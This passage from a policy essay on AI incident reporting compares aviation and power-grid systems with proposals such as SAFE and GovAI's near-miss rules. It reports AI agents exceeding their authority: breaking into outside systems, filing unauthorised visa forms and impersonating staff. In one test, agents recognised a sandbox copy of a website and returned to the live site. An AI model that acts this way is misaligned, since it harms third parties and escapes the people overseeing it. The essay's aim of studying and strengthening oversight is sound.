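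The guidance also sets up channels for sharing incidents and near misses with the three agencies, according to Hoefer. These channels could collect the near misses that databases built on press stories omit. GovAI, a think tank, has also recommended that reporting rules cover near misses.

All ten practices are voluntary, and in the NSA announcement the agencies only "strongly encourage" organisations to adopt them. A company that does so takes a legal risk. Hoefer shares McGregor's concern that a candid report could help someone sue the company, and adds that it could also help a prosecutor. The more thoroughly a company follows the advice on evidence, the more damaging its file could be if a court obtains it.

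### The White House process

The White House went beyond these agencies' voluntary advice. President Trump had created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force, on October 4. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the task force said that developers must immediately disclose unauthorised actions by their agents and cooperate with law enforcement. Cross (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that the task force called this "not optional".

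Anthropic itself had told the government about the visa applications, and had briefed the White House and notified each agency involved by the time it published its report. The demand for immediate disclosure therefore followed a case in which a company had come forward, but too late for the first application to serve as a warning.

At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, the task force asked Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a process for AI companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. Unlike the guidance, the process is meant to include attacks on AI systems by outsiders and jailbreaks, in which users trick a model into ignoring its safeguards.

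Michael will have to decide whether the process is for learning or for enforcement. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), presented at a NIST workshop in May, distinguishes incident reporting, which is formally notifying a designated authority of an event that meets some threshold, from information sharing, which is a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments so that all of them can learn. The task force's demand sounds like incident reporting, and law enforcement could be involved. If companies must report near misses through the same channel, they may describe them as cautiously as pilots would have described their mistakes to the FAA in 1975.

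Other work is moving more slowly. In November, NIST published *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a report on the May workshop, which had more than 400 participants. The report lists plans to update NIST's guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents and to do further work on collecting evidence and sharing information. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed a White House accord that commits them to controls and audits. Australia's government intends to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

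On November 30, more than six weeks after Michael got the assignment, Fischer and Presta wrote that AI companies still decide for themselves what, when and how to report.

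## Which parts of the aviation and grid models fit AI developers

AI companies still decide most of what they report, but the largest developers share some information with one another. Software and security firms have also drafted a plan for a confidential exchange of incidents and near misses, and the think tank GovAI wants near-miss reports to be compulsory. These schemes borrow heavily from older industries, and how well the borrowed parts work will depend on how closely an AI developer resembles a pilot or a power company.

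### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, 2026. Two weeks later the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, published a draft plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Red Hat and Hugging Face among the drafters. All of them belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, which had formed a week earlier.

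Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* describes a draft under which members would report an incident if an AI system entered someone else's system without authorisation, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that it had no permission. They would also report certain near misses. Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so a company would still have to report an incident if it had thought its agent was in a simulation. Members would keep the evidence, including the agent's instructions, the tools it used and the passwords or permissions it had.

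The table applies the main deadlines to the Medicare breach, as if OpenAI had been a member and each period had started on August 12, when its security team had documented the breach.

| Step | Deadline in the draft | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the affected organisation | As soon as possible | August 12 or soon after |
| Send SAFE a confidential report | 4 business days | August 18 |
| Publish preliminary facts, when appropriate | 30 days | September 11 |
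| Give an update on the fixes | 90 days | November 10 |

Members would also have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data, Cybersecurity Dive reports. OpenAI told Services Australia on September 10, one day before SAFE's rules would have required it to tell the public. But like the state laws, these deadlines would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI had documented the breach.

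SAFE would compare the confidential reports, warn affected organisations and look for safeguards that fail repeatedly. It might then publish recommendations and tests that other companies could run on their own agents. The draft calls for independent governance so that no single company controls the findings. Government agencies could take part only as observers.

SAFE would be more like NERC's event analysis than NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), because it would have companies report, set them deadlines and later ask for an account of the fixes. Unlike NERC, it couldn't fine anyone. An Nvidia executive told Axios that the plan follows NASA's system, and compared the software that runs an agent to an aircraft's flight recorder. But ASRS analysts work mainly from what people write and say, while airlines and accident investigators study the recorders.

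SAFE is still a proposal, and in September the Open Secure AI Alliance's website listed it as the current request for comments. The alliance had more than 120 members by August 4, including Visa, Intel and BlackRock, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Those three companies developed the agents involved in most of the year's known break-ins.

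### Should near-miss reports be compulsory?

In September, Zaheed Kara's GovAI brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, recommended changing the state and EU laws to require frontier AI developers to report near misses. The laws would also cover what models do during training, testing and internal use, where most of the 2026 break-ins began. Developers would have to preserve specified data, plan how to fix each failure and share the lessons, and somebody would check that they had made the changes.

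GovAI also wants independent investigations of the most serious incidents and near misses. OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face break-in, but GovAI says the voluntary investigations into this year's incidents left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited. EU law does not require outside investigations or require developers to share what they learn with competitors.

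The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, prefers voluntary channels for near misses. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and all six signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The agreement covers weaknesses in models, threats from attackers and dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security.

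The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported in February 2026 that members had exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety procedures, and that this had helped them improve their models. It did not report how often they shared or give an example of a fix. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which surveys AI companies about safety, had earlier found the details of how the agreement was used unclear. The three categories also fit attacks on a model better than a developer's own mistakes. For example, a member could share a new jailbreak under the agreement without mentioning that its agent had broken into a company.

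The Forum argued in a May 2026 issue brief that if a legal duty to report is too broad, the volume of reports will hide the serious ones. It also argued that companies will volunteer less information if sharing it can trigger the duty. When NERC narrowed its mandatory notices, it had a similar fear that companies would stop reporting the smaller events.

A duty to report near misses would be easier to enforce on AI developers than on pilots if the law let inspectors compare a developer's reports with its transcripts. Without that access, a developer could leave out a near miss as easily as a pilot could.

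### What engineers and outsiders know

Pilots who report to ASRS usually admit their own mistakes, while a report about an AI agent usually exposes a company. Managers and lawyers will edit that report before submitting it, as they do at power companies. SAFE's draft and GovAI's brief both focus on reports from organisations.

Engineers make slips too. Suppose one turns off a network filter on Friday to repair a test and forgets to turn it back on until Monday. No agent tries the open connection, so the transcripts contain nothing unusual, and only the engineer knows that the test ran all weekend without its main safeguard. If several companies had the same lapse, they would have good reason to make the filter turn back on automatically.

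People find many failures even where automatic monitors exist. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans reported 38.3 percent of incidents. The paper also finds that AI has no widely adopted system for detecting near misses.

A channel for individual staff could work like the railway system. The engineer would write to an outside body, which would remove names and pass the account to people at the company who could change the filter. As on the railways, the company itself would have to promise not to discipline anyone for an honest mistake reported this way.

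Developers could object that such reports would reveal details of unreleased models. A form could leave those out, since readers need to know about the filter and not how the company trained the model. Protecting the engineer's identity is harder. If only six people could have turned the filter off, the manager will probably guess who wrote the report. Holding reports for a month, as NASA did for the railways, would make guessing harder but would also leave other companies' filters off for longer.

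Reports could come from organizations that use AI as well as from a few developers. Matias and Zhang (2026) point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that by early 2026 people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools, and that half of the downloaded agents could work in unrestricted environments. A bank that uses an agent may see failures that the developer never sees.

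The bank then has to find the right recipient. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposes a centre that would pass each report to every affected company, because a flaw in one model often exists in similar ones. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* presents a working demonstration of a shared reporting form for independent researchers. Both projects deal mainly with flaws that outsiders can find by using a model, so they complement a reporting channel for staff but can't replace it.

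### What immunity could cover

SAFE offers companies no legal protection. Its draft states that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", as TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* notes, and lawyers could demand the records that members agree to preserve. Nvidia's deputy security chief told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. Security teams have long exchanged information about attackers, but they have less practice at describing how their own product attacked somebody else.

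GovAI recommends trying out safe harbours, which are promises of legal protection under stated conditions. Such a promise could do any of the following:

- stop a regulator from using the report as evidence
- waive the regulator's fine
- protect the company from lawsuits by people who were harmed

The FAA could offer pilots the first two by itself, because it controls the penalties they fear. An AI regulator could waive its own fines too. But if McGregor is right that companies mainly fear lawsuits, waiving fines would not address their main concern, and only legislators could protect them from lawsuits.

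An AI reporting system could waive fines for developers that promptly report near misses but exclude incidents that cause actual harm, just as the FAA's waiver excludes accidents. Suppose an AI agent finds a way into a hospital's network and a filter stops it. Nobody has lost anything, so the public gives up little by waiving a fine in return for a prompt report. If the agent gets in and copies patients' records, protecting the developer from lawsuits would leave the patients to bear the losses so that the industry could learn.

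A narrower rule could let the patients sue but keep the company's report out of court. The patients could still use the transcripts to show what the agent did, but they might struggle to show what the company had known beforehand. A candid report would reveal that knowledge, which could decide the case. I would not give companies this protection without evidence that it makes them report much more, which is a good reason to run trials first, as GovAI suggests.

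Even a waiver limited to near misses might be unpopular. In a comment on CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, one reader, Justin Philip Flores, doubts that lawmakers would offer AI companies immunity after a series of AI agents escaped over the summer. Conditions could make the waiver easier to defend. For example, a company might lose it for failing to fix the cause of its previous near miss, much as pilots lose theirs for five years after a violation.

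IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also suggests a financial incentive. Each developer would pay a deposit before joining a reporting scheme and get it back in stages for taking part in good faith. A company that deposited $50 million, for example, might recover $10 million a year. The deposit wouldn't help with lawsuits, and somebody would still have to inspect the company's records to judge its good faith.

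### Three details that identify a developer

Removing a pilot's name from a report leaves hundreds of thousands of people who could have written it. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models. Suppose there are ten, and a published account contains these details:

- The developer was preparing to release a model in June, which was true of four of the ten.
- An outside laboratory was running the test, which leaves two.
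- The agent had access to a web browser made by the developer, which leaves one.

None of these details names anybody, but together they do:

10 × 4/10 × 2/4 × 1/2 = 1 developer

If three details narrowed down 500,000 pilots by the same proportions, 50,000 would remain.

Analysts could leave out identifying details, but engineers elsewhere may need to know that an outside laboratory ran the test or that the agent used a browser. Analysts could instead wait until several companies had reported similar failures and publish a combined account, although they shouldn't delay a warning about an open network connection that long. Including reports from the thousands of businesses that use agents would make the reporter harder to identify, but a failure that occurs in only one model would still reveal its developer.

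A reporting system may therefore be more honest if it tells developers that outsiders will sometimes recognise them, and it could protect them by limiting what regulators can do with a report. Confidentiality still matters for individual engineers, because even if everyone knows which company made the mistake, few people outside it can tell who filed the report.

### Who can see an escaped agent?

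Radar shows when two aircraft pass too close even if neither crew reports it, but an AI agent's developer holds most of the records of what the agent did. Flores makes this the main objection to SAFE, asking what it can offer when the public knows nothing until companies choose to disclose it. Gabriel Accascina, the pilot and former United Nations official who wrote the article, replies that a shared record is better than none. That is true, but his reply leaves open how anyone would know what the record omits.

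Outsiders can detect some incidents, however. Flores describes how a cloud firewall caught an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba. The team training the agent first assumed it was an ordinary security problem, and recognised the agent as its own only after matching the firewall's timestamps with the training records. Hugging Face also detected the intrusion into its systems and contained it five days before OpenAI's disclosure.

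*Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes a case from October that suggests what happens when both sides have records. Trajectory Labs, which tests AI models, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched for answers on the live website of the research group Epoch AI, where there were none. They looked for hidden pages, tried to trick the site's database into running their commands, and impersonated Epoch's staff. When Trajectory Labs redirected them to a copy of the site, they twice worked out that it was a copy and returned to the real one.

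No one was harmed and no law required a report, but both organisations published detailed accounts on the same day in November. Trajectory Labs admitted that its oversight had lapsed when a manager went on medical leave, a fact that a transcript of the agents' actions would not have shown. Neely thinks each was candid because it knew the other would publish. One case can't prove this, and Neely acknowledges that both also had reputations to protect. Still, power companies are in a similar position when a large plant shuts down, because their neighbours' instruments record it.

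GovAI's proposal for more reliable agent attribution could open more AI incidents to outside checks. If website owners could tell whose agent had visited, they could ask the developer for an explanation, and an investigator could check whether the developer had reported the visit. An agent that breaks rules might also hide its identity, so developers would have to attach identification that the agent can't remove.

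Attribution doesn't help if a filter stops the agent inside the company, because no outsider sees the near miss. A developer can leave these near misses out most easily. To find them, an inspector would have to read a sample of the company's records, and the company would have to keep those records long enough. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), European rules require companies to keep logs for at least six months, but that period could end before anyone notices a slow attack. A developer that deleted its transcripts after six months would have lost the record of the January break-in that Anthropic found in August.

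### From thousands of alerts to one useful report

Uber's monitoring system covers more than 200,000 agent sessions a day, according to SiliconANGLE. Suppose that such a system flags 1 percent of them, and that a person needs ten minutes to check each one:

200,000 × 1% × 10 minutes = 20,000 minutes, or about 333 hours a day

That is a full day's work for about 42 people at one company. ASRS, which covers a whole country's aviation, receives about 500 reports per working day. If every AI developer forwarded every alert to a national office, the staff would never catch up. Chris Meserole, who runs the Forum, told Congress that sharing should favour "signal rather than volume" (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

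The company therefore has to do most of the sorting itself. It could start by grouping alerts that have the same cause. Anthropic's 20 visa applications would become one report, noting that the event happened 20 times. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count repeated failures as an open problem, but the cause matters more for learning than the total.

The company could then ask how many safeguards remained. If an agent tries a blocked website once and gives up, and three other barriers remain behind the block, the company can probably just log the attempt internally. If the agent gets past every barrier except the last, the company should report it at once. The NRC screens nuclear events similarly, though it can calculate the chance that each remaining safeguard will fail, and an AI developer mostly can't.

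This would allow a compromise between GovAI and the Forum: the law could require reports of agents that reached the last barrier and leave the rest to voluntary sharing. Legislators would need to define the reporting duty using facts that engineers can check quickly. LawAI commentary criticises the present state laws for making basic reports depend on several complex and disputed conditions at once. It is easier to check whether an agent sent a request to a system outside the approved list than whether the event increased the risk of a catastrophe.

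Companies could misuse the sorting to hide embarrassing events, so outsiders should check a random sample of the discarded alerts. If a company discarded 100,000 alerts and a sample of 1,000 included 3 serious events, the full set would probably contain about 300.

### Publishing the lesson without the recipe

Accascina reported to ASRS after entering controlled airspace by mistake. Another transmission had blocked part of the controller's message, so he thought he had permission to enter when the controller had told him to stay out. He proposes that SAFE follow the ASRS arrangement of "reports confidential, lessons public". Companies could correct errors and point out dangers before publication, but they would not decide what is published, and anything held back would need a documented reason and a time limit.

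An account of how an agent escaped may also teach attackers how to make one escape. The Forum plans to share some material only with selected recipients because it considers publication too dangerous. A database of unfixed weaknesses at every large AI company would certainly be valuable to attackers, and the experts whom Pustozerova and colleagues consulted warned that attackers might target the reporting system itself and that reports could leak sensitive data.

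An analyst can often share the lesson from an incident without revealing the method. Suppose a developer gives its agents stored copies of web pages, and an agent discovers that the server holding the copies will also fetch new pages from the internet. The maker of the server software needs the exact request the agent used, and should get it immediately. The analyst can tell everyone else to check whether their own server can fetch new pages, and publish more details once the maker has released a fix.

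Trade secrets need different treatment from dangerous details. A developer may be justified in withholding how it trained an agent, but not in withholding that it left a server connected to the internet, even if the mistake is embarrassing. Leaving out the company's name, as NERC does, would reduce the embarrassment.

Sharing the lessons only among members would also leave out many of the people who need them. Matias and Zhang describe a University of Toronto experiment in which openly available AI models powered a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer, and adapted its strategy as it spread. People can run such models without joining an alliance or buying anything from a large developer.

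### Who should hold the reports?

NASA can't punish pilots or make anyone repair a runway. Any organization that hosts AI reports would face some version of this trade-off between being safe to report to and being able to require fixes.

| Host | Example | Who pays | Can it punish the reporter? | Can it compel a fix? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public agency without enforcement powers | NIST | Taxpayers | No | No |
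| Regulator | The EU's AI Office | Taxpayers | Yes | Yes, within its legal powers |
| Industry body | Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | At most by expelling a member | Only if members agree |
| Non-profit | The group behind the AI Incident Database | Donors, grants or members | No | No |

A regulator seems the obvious choice to handle reports of serious incidents, where the public needs someone who can demand answers. It seems less suited to near misses, because companies may volunteer fewer of them after seeing the AI Office investigate OpenAI. A regulator may also fail to use its power to compel a fix, as the FAA did with the helicopter route.

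An industry body would have the engineers who best understand the failures, but it would depend on money from the companies it might have to criticise. Even willing members face limits on what they can share with competitors under antitrust law, and Meserole wants clearer guidance on those limits. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a new AI safety standards body without government oversight, which they hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. If it also received near-miss reports, the three companies would be judging one another's mistakes, and outsiders might never hear about them.

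A non-profit can be more independent, although that depends on its funders. SAFE falls between the last two rows because companies drafted the plan and a non-profit foundation published it. Accascina worries about SAFE's legitimacy outside the industry and its home countries. He compares it with the management of internet addresses, which began with an American policy paper in 1998 and stayed under American government stewardship until 2016. He wants international institutions to help define incidents from the start, but without a veto or access to confidential reports.

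NIST is the closest match to NASA. It has technical staff and no power to fine, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation already has voluntary channels with many developers. But NIST shares its new incident channels with the NSA and CISA, and the White House has demanded that developers cooperate with law enforcement. Companies may doubt that a near miss reported to one agency will stay there. They also don't know when the public could obtain what they send, and Meserole asks for clarity on this too. Congress could settle both questions by statute, as it did for the statistical agency that first handled railway reports.

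The remaining weakness is that NIST could not compel a fix. One solution would be to let it tell a regulator about overdue fixes without sharing the reports. Suppose a company reports that its filter failed and agrees to replace it by March. In June an outside engineer finds the old filter still running. NIST would tell the regulator only that the company had missed the deadline for replacing a filter, and the regulator could order the replacement.

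The regulator could easily guess that something had gone wrong with the filter, but the company would face a penalty only if it ignored the problem. The company might promise only easy fixes, so NIST's engineers would have to agree to each plan. ASRS has no further step when a recipient ignores an alert, and the railway teams managed without one only where managers were willing to act.

### Three indicators for an AI developer

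Judging a developer by its incident count would reward it for not reading its transcripts, since it would find fewer incidents. AI companies have an advantage over airlines here, because they can stage a realistic failure without endangering anyone.

The first indicator is the share of planted failures that the company finds and reports. With the company's consent, an outside tester secretly plants 20 failures in the company's test systems, such as an agent that gets past a filter to reach a fake hospital. If the company reports 12 of them, it scores 60 percent. The score drops if the company doesn't look for failures or doesn't report the ones it finds. Staff may learn to recognise the fake hospital, so the tester has to keep changing the failures and make them resemble real ones.

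The second indicator is speed, which is harder to measure fairly than it seems. Hoefer distinguishes the times when an incident happens, when the developer detects it and when the developer tells those affected. Measuring the whole period from event to warning looks sensible, since it would have exposed the 83 days in the Medicare case. But suppose a company warns people within 5 days in each of four cases, then searches its old records and finds a fifth event, which it discloses 205 days after it happened:

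(4 × 5 + 205) ÷ 5 = 45 days on average

The company's average has risen from 5 days to 45 because it searched for failures. To avoid penalizing searches, one could measure the time to detection only on planted failures, and the time from detection to warning on real ones. A company could still shorten the second period by delaying when it officially "detects" a failure. That period should therefore start at the first alert a person or monitor recorded, even if the company confirmed the incident later.

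The third indicator is the share of fixes that still work when an outsider recreates the failure. A developer can give an agent the same broken visa form a hundred times, whereas an airline can't send a crew back into the same storm. The outsider should also vary the task, because the developer might have trained the agent to handle only that form. Even then, an agent may not treat a recreated situation like the real one. Some agents, for example, recognised the copy of Epoch's website.

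Suppose one developer reads its transcripts carefully and another hardly looks.

| Indicator | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Real incidents and near misses reported | 40 | 5 |
| Planted failures found and reported | 16 of 20 (80%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Average time from first alert to warning | 3 days | 3 days |
| Fixes that survived a retest | 28 of 40 (70%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |

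On these invented figures, the careless developer has fewer incidents, warns people just as fast and has a better record on fixes. It does worse only at finding the planted failures. A board or regulator should therefore look at that indicator first, and give a developer no credit for speed or successful fixes until it finds most of the failures testers have planted.
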